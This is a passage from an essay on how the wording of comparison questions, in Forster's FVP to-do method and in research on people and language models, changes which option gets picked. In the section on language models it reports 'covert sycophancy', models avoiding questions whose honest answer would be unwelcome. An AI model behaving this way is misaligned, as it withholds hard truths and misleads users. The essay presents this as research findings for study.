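The first question was about single events, such as "A young person is killed by a gang". The other two were about the general problem, "Young people being killed by gangs". Only a comparison of the second and third questions therefore isolates the effect of question wording.

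The researchers expected each question to add a consideration. How bad a problem is for a country should depend on how bad each case is and how common cases are. Its priority should also depend on whether the government can do much about it. The researchers scored the problems under each question with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. Some of the ranks follow, based on each problem's average score for the two countries, with 1 as the worst problem or highest priority.

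| Problem | Worse event | Worse problem in the country | Higher government priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass shootings | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Children going hungry | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Deaths from shark attacks | 13 | 41 | 41 |
| Addiction to drugs or alcohol | 15 | 5 | 13 |
| Rising prices | 20 | 2 | 1 |

The ranks changed a lot between the first two questions. Scores under the two questions correlated at 0.65 in Britain and 0.74 in the United States. As the researchers had expected, problems that people thought common tended to score higher under the second question than under the first. A fatal shark attack, for example, is terrible but very rare, while rising prices affect nearly everyone.

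The correlation between the second and third questions was 0.94 in Britain and 0.90 in the United States. By the formula in the previous section, the two questions would lead to different choices in about 11 per cent of pairs in Britain and 14 per cent in the United States. These figures may be slightly too high, because random error in the scores lowers the correlation. But the differences were partly systematic, because problems that people thought the government could reduce more easily tended to score higher on priority than on seriousness. Addiction ranked eight places lower on priority, perhaps because people doubted that the government could do much about it.

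This is good evidence that wording can affect answers by changing what the question means, and it suggests how that might happen with a to-do list. "Which task matters more?" and "Which task should I do now?" will usually have the same answer, but the answer to the second also depends on whether working on the task now would achieve anything. A student may think the dissertation matters more than the laundry and still do the laundry, because the next chapter has to wait for a supervisor's comments.

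The same change of question can also affect some people more than others. American liberals and conservatives mostly agreed about which single events were worse, with a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, but the correlation was only 0.36 for problems in the country. In Britain, the left and right agreed almost as much under the second question (0.71) as under the first (0.81). Lauderdale and Blumenau found that the American groups disagreed more about how common the problems were, which helps explain the difference. Two people with the same to-do list could similarly agree about which tasks are unpleasant but disagree about which are important, so a change of question could affect one of them much more than the other.

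### What is right and what people would do

Psychologists who study moral dilemmas have compared two questions close to "endorse" and "choose". Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, gave 240 students 15 moral dilemmas and nine everyday ones. In the moral dilemmas, the students could sacrifice one or a few people to help a larger number. After each dilemma, they answered "Is it acceptable to…?" and then "Would you…?" On average, they called the sacrifice acceptable 43 per cent of the time and said they would make it 51 per cent.

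The direction of the difference depended on who the victim was. When the victim was a stranger, participants judged the sacrifice acceptable 50 per cent of the time and said "I would" 58 per cent of the time. When it was a close relative, such as a parent or sibling, the figures were 38 and 30 per cent. With equal numbers of the two kinds of dilemma, the average difference would have been zero.

In the everyday dilemmas, students chose the sensible option 89 per cent of the time under each question. One dilemma was whether to buy a new television or repair the old one for the same price. When one option is clearly better, both questions lead people to it. Likewise, a task that is better on every consideration should win under any wording. However, the students answered both questions in a fixed order, so some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent.

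*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) combined experiments that can separate opposing effects. Each dilemma has four versions, in which a moral rule either forbids or requires the action and the benefits of acting are either larger or smaller than the harms. People who said what they would do followed moral rules less than people who judged what was acceptable (*r* = −0.15), and were more reluctant to act at all (*r* = 0.22). The two groups were equally sensitive to the consequences.

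In the usual dilemma, where acting breaks a rule but saves more lives, weaker respect for rules makes people more likely to act, while greater reluctance to act makes them less likely to. These effects can cancel out, which may be why earlier comparisons of the questions gave inconsistent results. A test on a to-do list could have the same problem if "better" made people favour both important tasks and quick ones, because the effects could cancel out whenever the important task was the slower one.

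Both questions in these studies were hypothetical, so answers to "Would you?" don't necessarily show what people would do. Tassy and colleagues cite an experiment with real dilemmas, in which people agreed to inflict more pain on somebody than they considered acceptable.

Replacing one moral term with another has smaller effects. In *Wording Effects in Moral Judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) asked people about 15 situations, using the word "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, but the choice of word accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the answers. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can compare studies that use different words.

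*It's not right but it's permitted* (2017) disputes that conclusion, partly because everyone in the earlier study saw the blocks of situations in the same order. Its experiment had 660 participants, three dilemmas and seven terms. The differences were again subtle, but the paper argues that they matter for both theory and method. Both positions are reasonable, because a small average effect hardly matters when comparing the general results of two studies but can still reverse the answer of someone who is almost undecided.

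Some words also leave the standard unclear. *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* points out that many studies ask whether an act is "appropriate", which doesn't distinguish permitted acts from required ones. A student who calls an afternoon of video games appropriate may mean only that nothing is wrong with it. Comparing two tasks avoids some of this ambiguity, because the student must rank one above the other even when both are permissible.

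### School work and health

Teachers and examiners often compare pupils' work in pairs, usually with a broad question. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* (2022) gives the example "which script exhibits the best overall performance?" Each judge has to decide how much accuracy, style and content should count. *Exploring the scoring validity of holistic and dimension-based Comparative Judgements*, by Sickinger, Pill and Brunfaut, studies the alternative of judging separate aspects of children's writing in English as a foreign language. Replacing "Which task is better?" with "Which task is more urgent?" narrows the question in the same way. The answer is then clearly about urgency, but someone still has to decide how much urgency should count.

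Health researchers use paired comparisons to help put values on illnesses and disabilities. Participants in *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* chose which of two people was "healthier overall", while those in *A two-step procedure to generate utilities* chose which of two infant health states was "better". The studies used different health states, so comparing their results wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording.

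One pair from the first study shows why the wording might matter. Person A is in severe pain, exhausted, very anxious and losing weight. Person B's chest hurts only during hard physical effort, and the pain fades after a short rest. Both will have these problems for life. Someone who suspects that B has heart disease might call A healthier but would much rather live as B. People can take "Who is healthier?" as a question about the body alone, whereas "Which life would you prefer?" covers everything the illness does to a life.

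### How far this carries over to a to-do list

None of these experiments used people's own tasks, and none compared "want more", "better" and "endorse" directly. The closest comparison was between "prefer" and "better decision-making" in the van experiment, which found no clear difference. But collecting a coin isn't fun the way a video game is, and the participants had learned which results earned points, so they had little reason to prefer a path they thought was a bad decision. A student choosing between the games and the term paper does have such a reason, so the wording could matter more for a list of someone's own tasks.

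The question's wording could matter less to experienced FVP users who no longer notice it. The participants had just read their question for the first time, so they were more like new users, or experienced users who have just changed their question.

The result about political problems is the most likely to carry over to to-do lists, because the sample was large and the answers changed as you would expect from the meanings of the questions. A new question about tasks should likewise make the most difference when it gets the user to consider something they had been leaving out, such as a deadline or whether work done now would help. Someone who already thinks about deadlines when asked what they "want" may see little change.

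The participants also gave only stated preferences, and did not have to drive the van along the path they chose or fix the problem they put first.

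## Language models choosing between tasks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. When a model has to choose between two tasks, it picks some kinds of task much more often than others. Researchers call a consistent tendency like this a preference, without implying that the model feels anything.

Researchers have several reasons to measure which tasks language models choose. A model might work less hard on tasks it tends to avoid, or steer a conversation towards the ones it tends to pick. If it chooses B over A, C over B and A over C, someone could exploit it, as a trader could profit from a person who would pay for each of those swaps. Some philosophers think AI systems may have interests, and a model's choices might be evidence of what those interests are.

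Models are also convenient subjects for testing wording. Starting a fresh conversation for each request prevents a model's answer to "Which do you prefer?" from affecting its answer to "Which is better?", a carryover that complicates tests on people. A researcher can put the same pair of tasks to a model a hundred times, in both orders, for very little money. Still, thousands of answers from one model are like thousands from one person. They can show precisely how a question affects that model, but they provide little evidence about people or even other models.

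### What 20 models picked

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, collected more than 50,000 choices from 20 models for about $800. For each choice, a model saw two options, A and B, in random positions. It had to write its choice on the first line of its reply and then do that task.

In the first of three experiments, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one exactly twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. In the second, the models chose which of two questions to answer. People had written 180 of the 200 questions for the website Quora. The third used 180 work tasks from nine sectors of the economy, taken from the GDPval benchmark. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut off the models' responses to these tasks after 300 tokens (the short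 chunks of text that models read and write), but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

The models tended to pick the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the tasks needed equally long answers. This difference was larger in more capable models. Its correlation with a general capability score was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

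The other 20 questions in the second experiment were "leisure" questions. Wang and colleagues had let the models write about anything they liked, and then had another model write questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model picked these questions more often than any other kind. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgements did badly with all 20 models. A model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the rest, so the models may have favoured the style of the leisure questions as well as their subjects.

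Wang and colleagues scored the options with the Bradley-Terry model described earlier and converted the scores to the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen. Questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome scored 310 points lower than otherwise similar questions, so they would be chosen over them only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy" and suggest that newer models avoid questions that call for bad news, whereas earlier models flattered their users.

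Among the work tasks, the models most preferred those from professional, scientific and technical services and least preferred those from real estate. The models agreed less about sectors (median correlation between pairs of models 0.53) than about kinds of question (0.79).

The order of the two options often had a large effect on which one a model chose. The scoring included a term for this effect, which can be used to calculate how often a model would choose the first option if it had no other reason to prefer either.

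| Model | First of two equal questions wins | First of two equal work tasks wins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 99.6% |
| Mistral Large | 20% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT 5.4 | 41% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 52% |

Randomising the order of the tasks keeps this bias from favouring any particular task, but the bias can still outweigh nearly everything else. Llama 3.3 70B would choose the first of two work tasks 89 per cent of the time even if it were 600 points worse than the second. If that model worked through a to-do list with FVP, it would mostly end up with the first or the last task, depending on whether the question named the benchmark or the challenger first. Models that reason before answering had much weaker position biases on average, perhaps because they consider both options more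 fully.

Position bias also complicates the finding that more capable models are more consistent. Circular choices among the Quora questions became rarer as capability rose (*r* = −0.67), and the correlation mostly held when models with strong position biases were left out (−0.60). For the work tasks, leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that choices are incoherent whether the circles come from position or from anything else. That is a fair description of behaviour, but we can learn little about the tasks from a circle that disappears when the options swap places.

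### Does doing the task reveal a preference?

Wang and colleagues call these choices revealed preferences because the models have to do the task they pick. Experimental economists use the same reasoning when they give people the option they chose, so that people who answer carelessly or dishonestly risk getting an option they like less.

The argument that a choice reveals a preference when the chooser must then do the chosen task is weaker for models than for people. A student choosing between the term paper and the video games can imagine this afternoon and remember earlier ones spent on each. A model in this experiment writes A or B before doing the task, and it starts the next trial with no memory of the work. The prospect of doing the task can therefore affect the choice only through the instruction saying that the task will follow, combined with whatever the model learned about such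 work in training. So the claim that the choice is revealed depends on the instruction, which is itself part of the question's wording.

The experiments used three wordings. In the tedium experiment, models were told to "Pick one task to complete", which names no criterion. In the Quora experiment, they were asked for the question "you'd prefer to answer". In the GDPval experiment, the model was told that it would be assigned one of two tasks and that "we'd like to know which one you'd prefer" beforehand, as if someone else would make the final decision, and was then told to begin work on its choice. Because the instructions changed along with the options, it is impossible to tell whether the tasks or the wording caused the lower agreement about work tasks and Sonnet 4.6's switch from favouring the second option to favouring the first.

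This objection does little to weaken the result on tedium. The instruction was the same for tedious and creative tasks, so wording that made models favour short tasks in general would not have produced a difference between the two.

The result on unwelcome truths is more likely to depend on the wording of the instruction. A model might pick the more pleasant question when asked which it "prefers" and the harder one when asked which answer would do more good. If so, covert sycophancy would describe how models choose when they are free to follow a preference, but it would poorly predict their choices when they are asked to consider the user's needs.

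A direct test would ask the model the same question without asking it to do the task it chooses. This would be easy, because Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, already used the instruction and read the model's choice from the probabilities it gave to the first token of its reply, so the model didn't need to write any more. If the same models made the same choices whether or not the instruction mentioned doing the task, the word "revealed" would add nothing to the result.

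Other researchers use "revealed" more loosely. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They then compared these rankings with the values the models favored when choosing between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They call the first set of preferences stated and the second revealed, but both are stated by Wang and colleagues' standard, because nothing happened after either choice.

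The usual method makes the model pick one side in both the abstract comparisons and the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues' main result is that the two rankings agreed much better when the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the abstract comparisons, and those answers were left out of the rankings. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. A forced choice between nearly equal options is close to random, so leaving it out removes noise. But when they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because so few clear choices remained.

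The same models therefore showed a larger or smaller gap between stated and revealed preferences depending on which answers were permitted. The study concerns values, and the question hardly changed, but the finding also applies to tasks, since FVP doesn't allow "equal" as an answer either.

### Fifty ways to ask

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, varied the wording of the question. They had a model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" until they had 50 questions, including versions of most of the wordings that FVP users argue about. The phrasings included "the better choice", "rather go with", "personally endorse" and "stands out".

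They asked five models all 50 questions about 200 pairs of first names, 200 pairs of numbers and 200 pairs of invented city names, showing each pair in both orders. Each model made 20,000 choices for each kind of item. The table shows how much of the variation in win rates came from the question.

| Model | Numbers | First names | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
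| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 4.5% | 7.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |

In 12 of these 14 cases, the differences between questions were larger than chance would explain. Most of the remaining variation was noise. When Haiku chose between numbers, the question accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the pair did (19.5 against 9.9 per cent), but when it chose between first names, the pair accounted for six times as much as the question.

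The clearest outlier was "which one would you put first?" Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly answered with the name that came first alphabetically or the lower number. Blumer and colleagues' paraphrasing had accidentally produced a question about sorting, so the meaning had changed, as it does between "before" and "more than" in Forster's two questions.

That question also produced the most consistent answers. Blumer and colleagues ranked the items in the order that best fitted the choices, then counted the choices that contradicted it. For numbers, only 0.2 per cent of choices contradicted the order under "put first", compared with a third under "personally fancy". This supports the earlier suggestion that a question with one clear criterion prevents circular choices. By contrast, about 28 per cent of the choices between first names contradicted the best order under "personally endorse", one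 of the two worst results, perhaps because there is little about a name to endorse.

Better wording may not remove every inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings together predict a model's choices between jokes, facts or moral dilemmas better than any single ranking, even though the experiment varied the wording, the order and the labels of the options.

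Grammar had a separate effect, and commands such as "Please identify your preferred option" seemed to make Gemini 2.5 Flash favour whichever option came first. Questions that produced this bias when the options were names also tended to produce it when they were cities, which suggests that the wording was responsible. Some of the variation in the table may therefore come from changes in position bias. These changes would matter in FVP, where each pair has a fixed order, but they largely cancel out when a researcher shows every pair in both orders.

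Like the van's routes, however, names and numbers are a poor substitute for tasks, because they offer little reason to answer a question with "prefer" differently from one with "better". Changing the criterion could affect choices between tasks more than it did here. Grammar could affect them less, because a model has stronger reasons to choose one task over another.

None of these studies compared "prefer", "would rather do" and "better" on the same pairs of tasks. Doing so with Wang and colleagues' 720 pairs of work tasks would take 8,640 choices, with each pair shown in both orders, under all three questions, and with and without the instruction to do the work. At their average cost, that is less than $150 per model.

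### Paraphrase, purpose and polarity

Switching between good paraphrases of a question may affect a model's answer less than changing the situation in which the question comes up. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The models answered either directly or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

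For Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrases with the same meaning shifted the choices significantly in 3 of 30 tests, while a change of context did so in 22 of 60. The paraphrase result is weak evidence of any effect, because if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least three significant shifts about 19 per cent of the time.

This result covers only framing effects, because the paraphrases kept the meaning of the question. It doesn't show what happens when "prefer" is replaced with "better". Context can change the criterion even when the wording of the question stays the same. A country that is a good choice for a joke on Reddit may not be a good one for a school essay. The vaguer the question, the more context can affect the criterion. Someone who asks themselves "Which do I want to do more?" may likewise think of different reasons at the office than on a Sunday.

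The study covered countries and, in a second part, outcomes such as saving lives or receiving money. In the second part, the overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts (average correlation 0.96), but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another varied. For a typical pair, the highest rate was about two and a half times the lowest.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests its models' task preferences and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany the models. According to Wang and colleagues, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos examine how choices depend on a task's harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty and urgency, and on how much agency it gives the model. Trhlik and colleagues summarise the Claude Mythos Preview card as showing that the model's pairwise preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how,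 although the test covered only a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

Reversing a question can change a model's answers more than paraphrasing it does. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes a test in which models judged whether using a particular tool would be wise. Other versions asked whether it would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, or whether it was a mistake. Some models mostly answered no to every version. They said yes to "wise" only 15 to 20 per cent of the time and to the reversed questions only 9 to 26 per cent of the time, with one exception at 43 per cent. These models look cautious about the tool when asked if using it is wise, but keen to use it when asked the reversed questions.

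These were yes-or-no questions about one action, just as FVP's question is about one challenger. A model that tends to say no would keep the benchmark nearly every time if the question were "Do you want to do this more?" and replace it nearly every time if the question were "Would you rather leave this until later?" Asking the model to choose A or B avoids this problem but allows position bias.

Even when a question is precise, a model's answer may not follow it. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models factual questions, such as which of two rivers is longer. Half of the questions asked for the higher value and half for the lower, and each pair appeared in both orders. The models often contradicted the figures they gave when asked about each item separately. Order was the strongest shortcut the team examined. One small model was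 nearly twice as likely to be right when the item with the higher value was in the position the model favoured. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' answers more consistent with their own figures.

### Looking inside the model

A researcher who distrusts the question could try looking inside the model instead. While a model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched these numbers for a sign of how strongly a model tends to pick a task. They used two models with publicly available internals, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

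1. They had the model choose which of two tasks to complete, for many pairs from a pool of 6,000 tasks, and turned the choices into one score per task, *μ*.
2. They showed the model each task alone and recorded the internal numbers, *x*, at the end of the prompt.
3. They looked for weights *w* and a constant *b* that made *w*·*x* + *b* as close as possible to *μ*.

The weights define a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers. The further a task lies along this direction, the more often the model should pick it. The direction's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen for tasks that Gilg and colleagues had not used to find it. The predictions were nearly as good for whole topics left out of the fitting.

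The direction seems to track more than the subject of a task. When the prompt described the model as loving or hating cheese, the predictions for tasks about cheese shifted with its choices (*r* ≈ 0.95). Gemma normally rated harmful tasks well below harmless ones, but when it played a sadistic character, it rated the harmful ones higher.

Gilg and colleagues also used the direction to change Gemma's choices, by adding it to the internal numbers for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The share of choices a task won rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest push against it to about 99 per cent with the strongest push for it. In a small trial with Qwen, the same method moved choices by only about 6 percentage points, even though the direction predicted Qwen's choices better. The direction wasn't necessary for Gemma's choices, since 98 to 99 per cent of them stayed the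 same when the team removed it altogether.

According to some theories of consciousness, a being needs internal evaluations of this kind to have experiences that feel good or bad, but they aren't sufficient. Gilg and colleagues do not claim that the models have such experiences, and Wang and colleagues take no position. Whether models have interests remains open, and the question of wording doesn't depend on the answer.

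The measurement still depends partly on the comparison question. When Gilg and colleagues read a task's score, the model sees only that task and isn't asked which task is better. But they found the direction by fitting it to choices that the model had made under an instruction. If the instruction had asked which task was better, the scores and the direction might both have been different.

Although the direction came from choices about which task to do, it may capture something broader than wanting, closer to what a person means by "endorse". True statements also scored higher on it than false ones, which looks more like approval than desire.

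Task order can also affect a model's internal state. In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues took Gemma's internal state at the end of a prompt that listed two tasks and inserted it into a run with the same tasks in reverse order. In a set of 200 prompts, this flipped the choice about 84 per cent of the time. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the choice still flipped about 31 per cent of the time. The inserted state apparently included a decision to choose whichever task was in a particular position.

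A better use of the method would be to find one direction from choices under "prefer" and another from choices under "better", then compare the scores they give to the same new tasks. The angle between the directions would be a poor measure of how similar the scores are. When Gilg and colleagues found directions for Gemma playing seven different characters, the directions were almost unrelated (average cosine 0.09), yet each predicted the other characters' choices to some extent. If the two wordings gave nearly the same scores, that would suggest that the model treats the two questions as much the same, as Bradshaw seems to do. If the scores differed mostly on pairs like the term paper and the video games, the change of criterion would be the likely reason.

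## Choosing without an explicit question

Somebody who can't find a good comparison question can choose without one, by reading down the list and picking the tasks that stand out. Forster worked this way before he devised FVP, and he went back to it within weeks of publishing FVP.

### Forster's changes of mind

In Autofocus, an earlier system, users went through a long list page by page and did whatever stood out. The Final Version and then FVP replaced this rule with a question about what the user wanted to do. But in June 2015, about three weeks after Forster published the FVP question, his *Follow Up to the Productive Day Challenge* described a very productive day on which he hadn't asked it. He had found it "quicker and just as effective" to go for whatever felt ready.

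The day is weak evidence for that claim because he also worked on paper, marked few tasks, emptied his inboxes several times and set goals he was sure he could reach. He also reported no similar day when he used the question.

He came to call this version No-Question FVP. It alternates between two steps:

1. Action step: do the last marked task and cross it out.
2. Scan step: read from there to the end of the list and mark any tasks that stand out. Then go back to the action step.

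In April 2022, Forster wrote in *Some Aspects of NQ-FVP (Part 1)* that NQ-FVP is the system he keeps coming back to. He liked that it was fast and simple and relied on intuition about when a task is ready. He had also stopped using it several times, and in 2021 he spent weeks perfecting a new question.

### What else the question does

FVP's question sets a criterion and, by naming the benchmark task, makes the user compare other tasks with it. A task can stand out without such a comparison. But when a reader asked Forster whether he was still comparing each task with the last one he had marked, he answered "Maybe" and added that the key was not to do it consciously.

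If a task stands out whenever its pull is above some fixed level, the last marked task is the last one on the list to pass that level, and the user does it first even if an earlier one was much better. If five tasks pass and their order is random, the user starts with the best of them only one time in five. Someone who answered FVP's question without mistakes would start with the best one every time.

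Some of Forster's advice suggests that his own marks can work like this. In *Dotting Power*, Forster reminds users that they will do the marked tasks in reverse order, so if two tasks are already listed in the order in which they have to happen, the user should mark only the first. He also recommends having no more than about five marks on the list, which makes the order of the list matter less. In *Some Suggested Improvements to NQ-FVP*, Forster (2022) complains that the system concentrates on the end of the list, where new and unfinished tasks collect. A fixed level would have that effect, although users' mistakes also favour recent tasks in ordinary FVP.

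A beginner who took Forster's advice to drop the question found that everything on the list seemed to be "screaming for attention", and the day became one of "overwhelm". The beginner recovered by asking "What do I want to do more than *x*?" again, which narrowed the list to one task. The difference between passing a level and winning a comparison may also explain this. If every task stands out enough to pass the level, standing out gives no reason to start with any particular one, but a comparison still gives a reason to choose one.

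The beginner suspected that Forster could do without the question because he now asked it subconsciously. Forster replied that he didn't ask it at all. He thought the beginner's list might have been too long, and recommended starting a new one and building it up gradually. Another user kept the question because too many tasks stood out without it.

Shortening the question can also remove the comparison. Michael B. (2017) proposed "Now?" and "Next?" for a faster variant of FVP in *FastFVP Question Pair*, a post on Forster's forum. The questions were meant to get as close as possible to choosing tasks that stand out. If a task feels ready "now", the user does it. Otherwise the user looks for one to do "next", marks it and asks "Now?" again.

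Forster liked the sound of the pair but soon gave up, asking "Next to what?" He reasoned that if the new task should come before the one that didn't feel ready, the right word was "First?" If it should come after the task he had last finished, he was comparing it with the wrong task. Michael B. explained that "Next?" meant "what do I want to do next?" and had replaced a longer question about the next hour that hadn't had the intended effect. The single word worked for Michael B., who had shortened the question himself, but Forster had to guess the missing words.

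### The case for dropping it

The simplest argument for dropping the question is speed. If a user takes three seconds to ask and answer the question but only one second to glance at a task, scanning 79 challengers takes about four minutes with the question and 79 seconds without it. Bradshaw found that after a while he could use FVP with hardly any conscious thought and still pick out his most valuable task. He considers the wordless version easier as well as faster.

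The other argument is that a question can leave out things that matter. In *Standing Out*, Forster imagines choosing places to visit from a list of well-known ones. A person could score each place on a list of weighted factors, or just tick the places that stand out. He expects the second method to lead to more enjoyable trips if the person knows something about the places. He thinks people can trust the same process with their tasks, since they know their own lives better than anyone else does.

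A question might leave out parts of Bradshaw's wordless mixture of desire, obligation and endorsement. Taken literally, "want more" covers only desire, and "better" might not cover desire at all.

Some people also find that questions get in the way. A commenter on Forster's *A New Question* said that asking questions stopped them from moving forwards and made them drift, while standing out had made sense immediately. Other people couldn't understand standing out, and Forster spent a long time explaining it to them when he introduced Autofocus.

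### A criterion without a question

Forster's definition of standing out suggests that it does impose a criterion. In *Standing Out*, he says it happens when the conscious mind instructs the unconscious mind to find items that "fit certain criteria". For a task list, the instruction is to find what the user wants to do now. He tells users not to define "want", as he did in the FVP instructions. The user therefore still chooses by a vague idea of wanting, but sets this criterion once before the scan instead of repeating it at every task.

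Users can also change the instruction. In *Dotting Power*, Forster suggests telling the mind to pick only urgent tasks, to favour old ones, or to clear minor ones that have just arrived. He compares this to deciding to walk faster, which doesn't require thinking about each step. These instructions should change which tasks stand out, much as a new question would.

An unspoken criterion can change unnoticed. A student might start by choosing what he wants to do now and, after a few weeks, be choosing what he can finish quickly. If Bradshaw's feeling came to include less obligation, he would have no explicit question to compare it with. This may be one reason why returning to an explicit question could help with difficult tasks, as he suggested.

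By 2021 Forster himself thought that standing out picks up the good results of doing a task but misses the bad results of leaving it. In *A New Question for FVP, Simple Scanning and Life in General*, he compares this to a mistake he made as a child, when he repeatedly put off his homework for hours until he had to get up at six in a freezing bedroom to do it. He blames the delays on paying attention to how he felt about doing the homework and ignoring how he would feel about not having done it.

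His solution was to ask "What am I resisting *not* doing?" In FVP this becomes "What am I resisting not doing more than *x*?" He had tried "What if I don't do this item?", but thought it invited an intellectual answer when he wanted a quick feeling. "What am I resisting leaving undone?" worked less well for him, perhaps because "leave" sounds milder than "not". A reader who tried scanning for the pain of leaving tasks undone said it gave a different emotional evaluation from scanning for tasks that stand out, which would mean that standing out favours some considerations over others.

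The new question also caused problems. One user finished a large writing project early but asked the question almost obsessively, and sometimes picked trivial tasks that kept bothering them. Another user, in the comments on Forster's *Continuing the Experiment*, answered it with "Everything" and reported "absolute paralysis", so having a question doesn't always prevent overwhelm. A third asked what to do if the thing they resisted not doing was eating another doughnut. In *Update on the New Question*, Forster replied that his own answer would be "Leave it be!" He answered with what he endorsed, although the question was about resistance, just as Bradshaw chose the term paper although the question was about wanting.

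Forster eventually stopped putting the answer into words. In *A New Question*, he describes asking "What am I resisting not doing?" fairly often and then acting, which might mean carrying on, starting something else or stopping work. He compares this to steering a ship by small corrections. The method keeps the criterion but drops the list and the benchmark. Nobody else can tell whether the action answered the question, and Forster may not always be able to tell either.

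### Do reasons spoil a choice?

Forster claims that silent choosing is quick and that the unconscious mind gives better answers than the conscious one. The best-known experiments that seem to support him are about people who explain their preferences.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences for brands of strawberry jam with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who had not. In a second study of 243 students choosing college courses, those who analysed their reasons or rated every attribute of every course chose less in line with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

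But people can choose well without agreeing with experts. Someone who likes a jam that the experts don't can eat it without harm. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) made this point about the earlier work in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and ran an experiment that measured people's own satisfaction instead.

In one experiment, 43 female students looked at five posters, two of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and, with nobody watching, chose one to take home. Of the 21 students who hadn't given reasons, 20 took a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When a researcher phoned about three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied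 on a combined measure that included whether they had hung the poster up and what price they would sell it for.

Wilson and colleagues think that people focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as the joke on a poster, and change their preference to match. Later they return to their usual way of judging and regret the choice. The group was small, but the result is a good reason to be wary of explanations when choosing something for pleasure.

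Both groups in the poster study answered the same question when they rated how much they liked the posters, and differed only in whether they were asked for reasons. The study is therefore not evidence against asking a question. FVP's question doesn't ask for reasons, and Bradshaw's reasons, such as "the paper is due today", are much shorter than half a page on each task.

The effect may also be weaker for people who know the options well, and most people know their own tasks well. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analysing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics but not of those who knew a lot. A first reaction is also a better guide to a poster than to a term paper. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* explains the poster result by arguing that deliberation does harm when the immediate feeling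 is a good basis for the decision.

The finding complicates the earlier advice to write down reasons when two tasks are close. Writing down reasons reduced the effect of the question's direction in Hodges's study, but it could give too much weight to the reasons that are easiest to put into words. It should be safer for choosing between a tax return and a term paper, where the important facts are easy to state, than for choosing how to spend a free evening.

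### Unconscious thought

In 2006 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that people sometimes chose better after a distraction than after careful thought. In this kind of experiment, participants read many facts about several cars or flats. Some then think about the choice for a few minutes, while others do an unrelated puzzle. If the puzzle group picks the best option more often, the researchers conclude that its members thought about the choice unconsciously.

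Later studies have mostly failed to confirm the advantage. In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker repeated the experiment with 98 students, combined the results of 17 experiments and found little evidence for it. But a larger analysis by supporters of the theory found a small advantage that seemed stronger under certain conditions, such as when the choice was complex.

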